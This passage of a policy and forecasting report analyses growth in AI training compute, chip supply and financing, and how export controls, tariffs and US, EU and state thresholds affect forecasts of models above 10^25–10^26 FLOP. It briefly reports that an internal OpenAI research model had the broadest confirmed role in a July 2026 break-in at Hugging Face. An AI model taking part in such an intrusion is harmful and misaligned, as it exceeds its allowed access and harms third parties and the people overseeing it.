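Dean forecasts that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow 2.25x a year, from 1.35x growth in chip efficiency and 1.65x in chip production. The forecast also has the leading company's share of that stock growing 1.5x a year, so its own compute grows about 3.4x a year (2.25 × 1.5). Dean projected a stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million sold.

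Kumar and Manning used this 3.4x as the growth of all AI computation in the world. They describe the 1.5x as growth in the proportion of the world's chips that AI work uses, but in Dean's forecast it is one company's growing share. (They also swap the figures for efficiency and production, which leaves the product unchanged.) With 2.25x in its place, their weighted average becomes

0.75 × 2.25 + 0.25 × 6.3 ≈ 3.3

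instead of 4.1. That is at the bottom edge of their 90% range and below every alternative they tested. Over four years it means 2.5 times less compute, or 0.4 OOM.

Recent data favour the lower figure. The world's stock of computing power roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's computing power grew fourfold a year, which seemed to support the 4.1x figure, but that is the rate for one leading developer.

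Forecasters agree less about the share of compute that goes to training. Dean estimated 40% for the leading company through 2026, falling to 30% in early 2027 and 20% by the end of that year. Kumar and Manning used 40% for the whole world, falling to 30% in 2027. They contrast this with Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation whose online version had training at 90% in 2024 and 2025 and 70% from 2026 to 2028. *GATE*'s shares fall at nearly the same rate as Kumar and Manning's but are about 2.3 times as large, a gap of 0.36 OOM.

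Different definitions may explain part of the gap. Dean's 40% leaves out synthetic data (training text written by other models), which takes 20% of compute in 2025, and research experiments, which take another 5%. Including both raises it to 65%. Kumar and Manning suggest that GATE's figure may include experiments. Dean also calls these usage estimates a best guess but the chip production forecast "informed".

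Kumar and Manning's published results do not show how much the choice of training share matters, because the figures for their test of higher training shares duplicate those of another test. Their main forecast allows a rough estimate. It has about 15 new models a year in each order of magnitude (OOM) of compute below the largest run. If the largest run grows in step with total training compute, a 0.36 OOM rise in that total adds five or six models a year above a fixed threshold.

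Multiplying Dean's figures gives the share of the world's compute that the leading company spends on training:

| Training period | World stock (million H100-equivalents) | Leading company's share | Part used for training | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 to May 2025 | 10 | 6% | 40% | 2.4% |
| Jul 2025 to Feb 2026 | 18 | 9% | 40% | 3.6% |
| Apr 2026 to Mar 2027 | 38 | 14% | 36% | 5.0% |
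| Mar to Aug 2027 | 60 | 16% | 24% | 3.8% |
| Aug to Dec 2027 | 80 | 18% | 20% | 3.6% |

In Dean's forecast, the leading company triples its share of the world's chips, but the share it uses for training peaks at 5% and then falls because automated research takes up more of its compute. A developer can therefore come to dominate the industry without its training runs growing faster than the supply of chips.

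### Training growth of 5x on supply growth of 2.5x

The size of a run depends on the world's stock of chips and on how one developer uses it:

run compute = world computing power × share used by the run × utilisation × duration

If the compute used in a run grows 5x a year, world computing power grows 2.5x a year and utilisation stays the same, then the run's share of that power multiplied by its duration must double each year. The 2.5x figure is growth in the computing power sold each year, whereas a run uses chips already installed, but this makes little difference. After the installed stock tripled in 2025, sales growth of 2.5x a year would increase it 2.7x in 2026 and 2.6x in 2027.

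Suppose the largest run uses 5% of the world's computing power at the start of 2027. This is generous, because it would take nearly all the training compute of a company with OpenAI's share. If the length of the largest run stays the same, its share of the world's computing power has to double every year. That share passes 100% after log(20) / log(2) = 4.3 years, in spring 2031.

Longer runs would postpone the limit. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have lengthened by 1.4x a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3x to 1.5x), and that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. A developer with a fixed release date can start early with today's chips and methods or wait for better ones. If hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length T that ends on date D achieves

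effective compute ∝ T × e^(g(D − T))

which is largest when T = 1/g. With price-performance growing 1.35x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, g is ln(1.35 × 3) = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's median, which has a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Faster algorithmic progress lowers the ceiling. At 6x a year it would be under six months.

The next table compares a fixed run length of 100 days with one that starts at 100 days and grows by 1.4x a year until it reaches nine months.

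| Start of | Share needed, duration fixed | Duration if growing | Share needed, duration growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 100 days | 5% |
| 2028 | 10% | 140 days | 7% |
| 2029 | 20% | 196 days | 10% |
| 2030 | 40% | 274 days | 15% |
| 2031 | 80% | 274 days | 29% |
| 2032 | over 100% | 274 days | 58% |
| 2033 | | 274 days | over 100% |

While duration grows, the share has to rise by only 2 / 1.4 = 1.43x a year. Duration reaches its ceiling at the start of 2030, and the share then has to double every year again. The share passes 100% in autumn 2032, about a year and a half later than with a fixed duration.

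Most of that extra time may already be gone. If Epoch AI's trend holds, training runs will reach their maximum length in May 2027 (90% interval August 2025 to September 2029), so a typical frontier run would last about 7.6 months at the start of that year. Lengthening that run to 8.6 months would delay the limit by only two months. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute slows from 5x to about 3.6x a year unless developers add chips faster than before.

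A share of 100% is impossible in practice, so the slowdown would come earlier. If one developer could obtain at most 40% of the world's compute and devote at most 40% of that to a single run, a run could use at most 16% of the world's compute. The required share passes 16% in autumn 2028 if runs last a fixed 100 days, and in early 2030 if they lengthen as in the table. If supply grew 3x a year instead of 2.5x, the 100% limit at fixed duration would be 5.9 years away instead of 4.3. At 2x a year, it would be 3.3 years away.

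The duration limit applies to a single run, but California's count also covers later training of the same model, so a developer can keep adding to the legal total after nine months. In Dean's scenario, for example, almost all training in 2027 goes into further work on a model from 2026.

Growth in training compute would fall to 2.5x a year once developers stopped increasing the share of chips they use and the length of training runs, but an interval based on past trends cannot show this slowdown. That rate is far outside Epoch AI's range of 4x to 6x and nearly six standard errors below the central estimate. The regression gives it almost no probability because developers could still use more chips or run them for longer in every year of the sample. More years of the same growth would narrow the interval further, while bringing developers closer to the limits on share and duration.

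If growth slows from 5x to 2.5x a year, a forecast that misses the break overestimates training compute by a further 0.3 OOM each year. After two years the error is 0.6 OOM, which is more than the 0.49 OOM margin of the narrow interval in the earlier three-year example. An interval that accounted for the limit would extend further down than up from about the time the limit could take effect.

### How much room is left

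So far, supply has kept up enough for leading developers to grow as fast as before. TSMC had announced that packaging capacity would grow 1.6x a year, according to Dean, but it grew nearly 1.9x in 2025, and the packaging bottleneck eased within about a year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15% to 20% of operating compute at the end of 2025, and expects both companies' shares to keep rising because their revenue is growing so fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

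In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five, so they could keep outgrowing the industry until about 2030. After that, their growth would depend on total chip production.

This is a good reason not to include the break in forecasts for 2027 or 2028. It is a weaker reason to expect 5x growth in training runs, because the illustration uses 4x and the two companies also need chips to serve their users. They also compete with each other for chips. If each had 40%, neither could use more than that for a single run.

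The size of individual sites is a closer limit. If the operating stock grew 2.7x from 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 5% of it at the start of 2027 would be about 2.1 million H100-equivalents. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2, has 1.5 million. Either a run with a 5% share would have to combine several sites, or the largest share today is below 5%. Halving the starting share would move every date in the fixed-duration calculation back by one year.

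Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3x a year. The compute used in single-site training runs could therefore grow 4.6x a year while the runs also get 1.4x longer each year, but only 3.3x a year once they reach their maximum length. Developers can avoid this limit by splitting a run across sites if they can keep the connections between the sites fast enough.

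### What keeps investment going

All of these supply figures depend on continued investment. Fitzgerald counts over $210 billion of capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. Their combined forecast for the year rose from about $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October. So the companies that control these budgets underestimated their spending by about 14%, or 0.06 OOM, less than a year ahead. An outsider forecasting five years ahead should expect a much larger error, so the 33-fold spread between Epoch AI's investment scenarios for 2030 is not excessive.

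Higher spending and better performance per dollar have contributed roughly equally to the recent growth in chip supply. Capital expenditure at the large cloud companies has grown about 70% a year and performance per dollar about 49%, which together increase the computing power of new chips about 2.5x a year (1.70 × 1.49). The companies' operating cash flow has grown only about 23% a year. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Epoch AI, using five companies' securities filings, calculated that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. If the companies then limited spending growth to 23%, the computing power of new chips would grow about 1.8x a year.

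To grow faster than their cash flow, the companies have to use their reserves, sell shares or borrow. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that large technology firms will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with investment-grade credit ratings.

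Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that lenders are unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Its case study is Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic, and lent about $15.2 billion for five data centres.

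Suppliers made much of this financing possible. Broadcom, which profits when Google's chips sell, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of that debt pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such guarantee, is repaid last and pays 8.5%. Investors were therefore willing to take some risk on Anthropic directly in return for higher interest. Google gives conditional support for the data centres if the company renting them fails to pay.

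Suppliers' guarantees of their customers' debts are also a reason for concern, because if AI revenue disappoints, the suppliers lose sales and have to cover those debts at the same time. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that AI financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes stress in one area more likely to spread to another. It also describes repeated swings in investors' expectations of AI earnings. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that earlier that month the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said AI investment could threaten stability if markets overvalue the returns, profits arrive late or public trust weakens.

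Epoch AI's case study and the Bank's warning are compatible. Anthropic's deals are evidence that money was available in 2026, before a downturn had tested the guarantees. The Bank gives no probability of a downturn, so forecasters cannot take a number from its warning. The warning does support an error distribution in which investment usually follows its trend but occasionally falls far below it, for all developers at once and for several years.

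The effect on compute would be slower than the effect on spending, because chips already installed keep working. If capital expenditure stayed at its 2026 level while performance per dollar kept improving 1.49x a year, the world's stock of computing power would still grow 1.9x in 2027 and 1.7x in 2028. It would be 0.29 OOM lower after two years, and 0.48 OOM lower after three, than if sales had kept growing 2.5x a year. The three-year example earlier gave investment a standard deviation of 0.45 OOM, which implies an almost one-in-seven chance of an outcome worse than this freeze. That looks too pessimistic for the world's total supply. It is more reasonable for the largest run, since a developer short of money could also cut training to keep serving paying customers.

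Growth could be just as hard to sustain even without a crisis. Epoch AI calculates that once leading developers can no longer take a larger share, keeping their compute growing 4x a year would require total capital expenditure to more than double annually. Even just doubling each year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 7% or 8% of the world's current output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

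OpenAI's own plans have included a slowdown in compute growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) converts the company's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported in the press, to FLOP by assuming that performance per dollar will improve at its 2018–2025 rate. On that assumption, OpenAI's compute grows about as fast as the past trend until around 2028 and more slowly after that.

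They then estimated the effect on AI capabilities, measured by the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In their model, task length grows in proportion to compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. Models that complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability the delay would be seven years. These delays depend on the assumption that AI cannot speed up research without more compute, but the compute projection, which is what matters for a legal threshold, does not.

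The path combines OpenAI's spending on training and experiments, so it does not give the size of any single run. It may also be out of date. By May 2026, OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute that year, triple its 2025 figure. Its internal forecast for data-centre power in 2027 implied growth of about 2.5x a year from 2025, compared with 3x a year in the two years before.

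## Policy that changes compute growth or the threshold itself

Governments can make chips scarcer or more expensive, and they can change the legal threshold. Epoch AI's projection of model counts accounts for neither. Epoch AI says the projection leaves out wars, natural disasters and, "perhaps more relevantly", the effect of regulation on the number of models above a threshold. Any forecaster would find that effect hard to include, because policy changes abruptly, there are few past cases, and policymakers can respond to the forecast itself.

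### Why a bell curve misstates policy risk

Prices and budgets change a little every quarter, so forecasters can use a long record of small changes to estimate how much they vary. An export rule or a statutory threshold usually stays the same for months or years and then changes in a day.

Suppose that a forecast of the largest training run three years ahead has a standard deviation of 0.30 OOM if policy stays the same, about as much as the narrow interval in the earlier three-year example. Suppose also that there is a one in five chance of restrictions that make the run ten times smaller. On average, policy then lowers the run by 0.2 OOM, and the overall standard deviation is

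√(0.30² + 0.2 × 0.8 × 1²) = 0.50 OOM

A forecaster could replace the two-outcome distribution with a bell curve that has the same average and spread. The table compares the two, with all values relative to the forecast under unchanged policy.

| | Two outcomes | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 90% interval (OOM) | −1.20 to +0.46 | −1.02 to +0.62 |
| Chance of a run more than 1 OOM below | 10% | 5% |
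| Chance of a run 0.4 to 0.6 OOM below | 7% | 13% |
| Chance of a run more than 0.5 OOM above | 4% | 8% |

The bell curve halves the chance of a very small run and doubles the chance of a very large one, even though restrictions can only make runs smaller. It also puts too much probability on the middle outcomes, which correspond to partial restrictions that governments are unlikely to impose. A wider curve would reduce the error for very small runs but increase it for very large ones.

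Even a correct 90% interval can obscure the risk of restrictions. If their probability is 4% instead of 20%, the interval extends 0.65 OOM below the forecast, compared with 0.49 OOM if there is no policy risk. The tenfold cut (1 OOM) lies well outside both, so a reader would learn more from a separate statement of how likely the restrictions are and how large their effect would be.

Forecasters have little to base such a probability on. The US federal government has adopted two compute thresholds of 10^26 operations for general AI models, one in the executive order of October 2023 and one in an export rule of January 2025, and has withdrawn both. A forecaster who initially treated every probability of withdrawal as equally likely, then saw two withdrawals in two cases, would still have a 90% range from 37% to 98%. Even that range is too narrow, because the same change of administration ended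 both thresholds.

The forecast can also influence the policy. Epoch AI concluded from its projection that regulators with a fixed threshold would have to handle a fast-growing number of models or raise the threshold over time. If they raise it, fewer models will be regulated than projected, even if the compute forecast was right. Someone who later compared the two numbers would count this as a failed forecast.

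### Export controls, tariffs and permits

US export controls limit which AI chips companies can sell to China, and the limits have changed repeatedly. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, a chip designed for China under the earlier limits, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. In July, Nvidia reported that the government would grant licences. In December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. On 13 January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would deny licences for such chips and began reviewing applications case by case.

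The H20 performs about 150 trillion 16-bit operations a second and the H200 about 990 trillion. In nine months, the US government went from blocking the slower chip to considering licences for one 0.8 OOM faster, a change that no steady growth rate describes. A licence also doesn't guarantee a sale, since Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025.

These decisions affect the largest run less than they might seem to, because American companies have so far trained the largest models. Epoch AI's 2025 study of AI supercomputers found that about 75% of the computing power in its sample was in the United States and 15% in China. If a tenth of the American chips had gone to Chinese buyers instead, American capacity would be 10% lower (0.05 OOM) and Chinese capacity 50% higher (0.18 OOM). If compute grows 0.7 OOM a year in both countries, American developers would then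 reach any given threshold less than a month later and Chinese developers about three months earlier. To estimate the controls' actual effect, a forecaster would also need figures for smuggling, for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and for China's own production, and public data on all three are poor.

Tariffs affect compute growth through the price of hardware. In April 2025, the United States exempted semiconductors and servers from its new general tariffs. In August, President Trump spoke of a tariff of about 100% on chips. The proclamation he signed on 14 January 2026 was much narrower. It set a 25% tariff on certain advanced AI chips and exempted those for data centres in the United States.

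With a fixed budget, a 25% tariff on all hardware would reduce the compute a developer could buy by 0.10 orders of magnitude (OOM), or nearly two months of growth. A 100% tariff would reduce it by 0.30 OOM, or about five months. With the exemption, a developer that builds in the United States loses almost no compute, so the details of the exemption matter more than the tariff rate. Even the largest of these losses is smaller than the uncertainty about investment.

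Permitting affects when new capacity opens. An executive order of 23 July 2025 told federal agencies to speed up permits for large data-centre projects, including those that add more than 100 megawatts of demand. According to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter June 26 2026* (2026), a House subcommittee approved the Ratepayer Protection Act on 24 June 2026. The bill would make large electricity users pay the full cost of the grid upgrades their facilities need. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI had already promised to cover their data centres' energy costs, so the bill would probably change their plans less than those of companies that had not.

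A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so a permitting decision made now would hardly change the capacity available before 2029, but it could matter a good deal after that. The record computing capacity at a single site has grown 3.3x a year, so a six-month delay to the largest site would reduce available capacity by about 0.26 orders of magnitude, unless the developer could use other sites.

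### A US threshold that disappeared before it took effect

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published in January 2025, mainly set rules for exporting AI chips. It also controlled exports of unpublished model weights (the trained parameters) if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

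In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast that 45 to 148 models would exceed this threshold by the end of 2028. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the framework and would not enforce it. The forecast interval did not account for this possibility, and the number of models the framework would regulate fell to zero.

The work still proved useful, because California put the same figure into law four months later, and New York and Illinois followed. Nobody could have predicted that from a compute trend. The three state thresholds are also not independent, because a single federal law could displace them all. DLA Piper's *US Federal* describes one possible route, the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026. It would override certain state AI laws and require audits and reports from frontier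 developers, but its sponsors had not yet introduced it in Congress.

A federal replacement could also use a different number. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework* that federal duties should apply to companies whose models need more than 10^25 FLOP and that have either AI revenue above $500 million a year or AI research spending above $1 billion. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year. The proposal lowers the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP but could add few companies, because the financial criteria would exclude most smaller developers. Anthropic also opposes overriding state law unless Congress passes a rigorous federal regime.

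California may change its own law too. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises recommendations that the state published on 18 November 2026. They include baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing through training and deployment, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. These are still proposals, although the governor's press release presents them as settled progress. If the Legislature applied baseline standards to every AI company, fewer of the state's duties would depend on the number of models above 10^26 FLOP.

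### The European debate over 10^25

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the European Commission can change the EU threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. They have three months to object and can extend that by another three. Unless both say sooner that they will not object, a change adopted in December 2026 could not take effect before March 2027.

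It is less certain whether a change would raise or lower the threshold. Under the article, the Commission is to consider better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, because more developers can pass a fixed one, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a model can reach a given capability with less compute.

Most public pressure has been for a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 30 July, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the classification. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification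 of digital rules.

When the Commission proposed its simplification package, the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025, the technology lobby group CCIA complained that the package had missed the chance to raise an "outdated" threshold (Euronews, 2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among that year's priorities for secondary legislation. The note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. A forecaster reading it at the time could reasonably have expected a decision within the year.

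Bertuzzi reported, however, that by 9 April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The final *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), dated 8 July, left the rules for models with systemic risk unchanged, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*. The European Parliament's implementation timeline, updated on 21 October, lists seven milestones up to August 2028, none of which is a new threshold. As of early December 2026, the threshold is still 10^25, with no public commitment to change it.

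Political attention had meanwhile moved towards stricter oversight. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a late September New York Times report that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had yet to decide whether to step up regulation, and were weighing the economic and geopolitical disadvantages of doing so if other countries did not follow. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, criticised the Commission for enforcing the act too weakly. This pressure may make the Commission reluctant to exempt models by raising the threshold.

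Limited staffing is an argument in the opposite direction. The AI Office, which enforces the rules, has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to the same report. Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 would give the unit nearly two models per person.

If the Commission raised the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the number of models above it at the end of 2028 would fall from 165 to 81, which is below their 90% interval for 10^25 (103 to 306). The change would equal about 17 months of growth in frontier training compute, several times the delay from a 100% tariff.

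### How developers may respond

Developers may also respond to a rule by training just below its threshold, keeping a model out of a market or slowing down together. The evidence for these responses is very uneven.

Companies will redesign a product to stay just below a technical limit when a large market depends on it. The best evidence comes from chips. US export controls in October 2022 covered powerful chips that could exchange data with others at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 transferred data at exactly that speed, and within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version limited to 400 gigabytes a second.

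There is no comparable case for training compute. Many leading models of 2024 and 2025 were below 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's explanation is that extra compute gave better returns after pre-training, which could account for this even if no developer considered the law. Deliberate avoidance of the threshold would produce the same pattern, but it would be very hard to detect because estimates of undisclosed compute are too rough to show whether a model is just above or just below 10^26 FLOP.

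Avoidance seems most likely when a planned run would only slightly exceed the threshold. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP could get below 10^26 by trimming it by a tenth, with little loss. A developer planning 5 × 10^26 would have to give up about a year of growth, which is a lot to sacrifice to avoid disclosure duties. In the United States, the duties attach to the developer, so a company that already has one model above the threshold gains little by keeping the next one below it. Avoidance could be worthwhile more often in Europe, where the duties attach to each model.

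If every developer with a model between one and two times the threshold reduced its training compute to stay below the threshold, the yearly count in Kumar and Manning's forecast would fall by four or five models. At 10^26 FLOP, the median forecast adds 17 models in 2026, so this would remove about a quarter of them. That is an upper limit on this kind of avoidance, and the real number is probably much smaller.

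Companies do sometimes keep a model out of a market, although in the known cases the reason was not a compute threshold. In July 2024, Meta told the news site Axios that it would not offer its next multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text) in the European Union because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. The duties tied to the 10^25 threshold did not yet apply.

The US government held back AI model releases in 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get approval before any foreign national could use its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to FGS Global. The controls forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to Mythos, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The administration also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. ARI, an advocacy group that wants federal safeguards, calls the result a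 de facto licensing scheme in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*.

None of this depended on a compute threshold, but it affects the forecasts because they count only released models. Keeping a model inside a company doesn't reduce the compute it used, but it removes the model from the count. Some laws may still apply to such a model. California already asks large developers about risks from internal use, and Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU AI Act may also apply to models that a company uses only internally. The article starts from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI found that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

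The New York Times report that Uuk summarises takes a different view, describing enforcement over the same break-in as unclear because the act generally exempts testing before release. The two readings may be compatible, since a company can test a model and also use it internally, but regulators have yet to settle where testing ends and internal use begins. Until they do, a forecast of released models gives an uncertain lower limit on how many models the law covers.

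Agreements to slow down are the most speculative of these responses. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must improve models more slowly. Constantin reports that Amodei ruled out stopping altogether and asked the US government for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. More than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked for a pacing mechanism in July. Von der Leyen called for pacing frontier models in her annual address on 16 September, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

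These statements are evidence that a slowdown has become more likely, but they don't tell a forecaster how much compute it would remove. By pacing, Amodei means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm it, which sets no limit on the size of a training run. The effect depends on what developers do with the extra time:

- If each yearly step in size takes 15 months instead of 12, growth falls from 5x to 3.6x a year. After three years, the largest run is 0.42 OOM smaller than it would have been.
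- If developers delay only the releases and keep training on schedule, the largest run is just as large, but the count of released models falls behind.
- If they use the time to build more capacity before the next run, that run may be larger than it would have been.

A forecaster could assign probabilities to these cases but couldn't check them against the past record. California's recommendations raise a similar problem. They would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors. A cap might slow investment, but it might also free chips for training, because automated research takes compute away from training in Dean's forecast. It is therefore unclear whether a cap would make the largest training run larger or smaller.

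### The case for assuming current policy

With so little information, a forecaster may reasonably assume that current policy continues. That forecast is often the right one for a lawmaker choosing between options. Suppose the Commission wants to know how many models it would supervise in 2028 at thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts are 165 and 81. A forecaster who gave each threshold an even chance would report an average of 123, which would be wrong whichever threshold the Commission chose. That average would also depend on a guess about the decision the Commission is using the forecast to make.

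Budget forecasters do the same. The US Congressional Budget Office projects spending and revenue on the assumption that current laws generally stay as they are, so that Congress can see what a bill would change. Readers don't take this baseline as a prediction that Congress will pass no laws for ten years.

This defence covers only decisions the reader controls. The Commission doesn't set US export controls or tariffs, so they are uncertain to it in the same way as chip prices, and the interval should allow for them. A state agency planning its staffing cannot set the threshold, so it still needs an unconditional forecast.

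Comparing threshold options also takes more than changing one number in a model. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust to the new rules. The spread of model sizes in the Epoch database comes mostly from years when no law used a compute threshold. If developers start to avoid 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, fewer models will exceed each threshold than the old distribution implies. The size of the error would depend on how strict the duties are, which is also part of the lawmaker's decision.

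A useful label would give a date and name the rules that matter most, for example "assuming the EU threshold, US chip export rules and tariff exemptions in force on 1 December 2026". If one of those rules changes, the reader knows that the interval no longer applies. A vague label does not help much; the general warning that came with the 1980 oil-price projections did little good.

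## From uncertain compute to uncertain dates

Agencies and developers plan around dates, but the intervals so far are ranges of compute at a given date. Converting compute into dates mostly means dividing by a growth rate. Because that rate is uncertain, a threshold crossing is more likely to come years late than years early.

### The crossing-date formula

If growth stays constant, the largest run reaches a threshold after

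years to crossing = (log threshold − log current compute) / growth rate

With logarithms to base 10 and growth in OOM a year, the numerator is the distance to the threshold in OOM. A threshold of 10^28 FLOP is a useful example because no known model is close to it, though no law uses it. The largest known run, according to Epoch AI, is Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 1.3 OOM below the threshold. If compute grows at 0.7 OOM a year, it covers that distance in 1.86 years.

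The crossing falls in May 2027 if the count starts at Grok 4's release in July 2025. If the largest run has not grown since that release, the count starts in December 2026 and the crossing falls in October 2028. If a developer has trained a model with 10^27 FLOP without disclosing it, the second date moves from October to May 2028.

Each term of the formula can be wrong, with different effects:

- The threshold is a fixed number, but people may disagree about which operations count towards it. Erben and colleagues report that about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1 went into post-training. For a model like that, a forecast of pre-training alone is 0.10 OOM too low and puts the crossing almost two months late.
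- An error in current compute shifts the date by the same amount however far away the threshold is. At 0.7 OOM a year, a factor of two is worth five months. When Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores, the 90% range of its errors reached a factor of five, which is worth a year.
- An error in the growth rate matters more the further away the threshold is.

The next table gives the years to crossing for several growth rates and distances.

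| Growth a year | 1 OOM away | 2 OOM away | 3 OOM away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x (0.40 OOM) | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 4x (0.60 OOM) | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 5x (0.70 OOM) | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 6x (0.78 OOM) | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 10x (1.00 OOM) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The lowest rate is the current growth in the computing power of chips sold, from Epoch AI's dashboard. It is 0.3 OOM a year below 5x, and the highest rate is the same distance above. For a threshold 2 OOM away, the lowest rate delays the crossing by just over two years, while the highest brings it forward by less than one. The time to the crossing is the distance divided by the growth rate, so each further drop in growth of the same size adds more delay than the last.

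A short data series makes the imbalance extreme. Using data since February 2022, Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4x a year, with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. That interval is nearly symmetrical on a log scale, but tenfold growth takes 1.6 years at the central rate, 0.9 years at the top of the interval and 5.7 years at the bottom.

Compute that is below a threshold never crosses it if growth is zero. If a forecaster gives the growth rate a normal distribution, some of the probability falls on rates at or near zero, so the average crossing date has no finite value. Medians and percentiles do not have this problem, and neither does the probability of crossing by a given date.

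The uncertainty around published dates is lopsided in the same way. Epoch AI estimated that training duration would stop growing in May 2027 by drawing pairs of trends at random and recording when each pair met. The 90% interval runs from 21 months before that date to 28 months after it.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a one-year limit instead. The compute of frontier models grows 4.8x a year, while the compute their hardware could supply in a one-year run grows 3.2x, so the gap closes by only 0.18 OOM a year. The two trends meet in March 2029, with a 90% interval that extends 13 months earlier and 20 months later. With a three-year limit, the date moves to 2031, and even the 80% interval runs from 2028 to 2039. The formula accounts for the later date, since tripling the limit adds 0.48 OOM to the gap, and 0.48 / 0.18 is 2.7 years.

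### From an interval in compute to an interval in dates

In the earlier three-year example, the 90% interval had a half-width of 0.49 OOM with fixed inputs and 0.94 OOM with uncertain inputs whose errors persist. At a growth rate of 0.7 OOM a year, these half-widths are equivalent to about 0.7 and 1.3 years.

Division is only an approximation, because it assumes that the interval stays as wide as it was at three years. In fact it keeps widening. To get the dates more exactly, a forecaster finds where each edge of the interval meets the threshold. The upper edge gives the early limit and the lower edge gives the late one. If the threshold is 2.1 OOM above today's largest run, so that the central forecast crosses it in three years, the results in years from now are:

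| | Dividing by 0.7 | Where the edges meet the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs fixed | 2.3 to 3.7 | 2.3 to 3.8 |
| Inputs uncertain | 1.7 to 4.3 | 2.0 to 5.2 |

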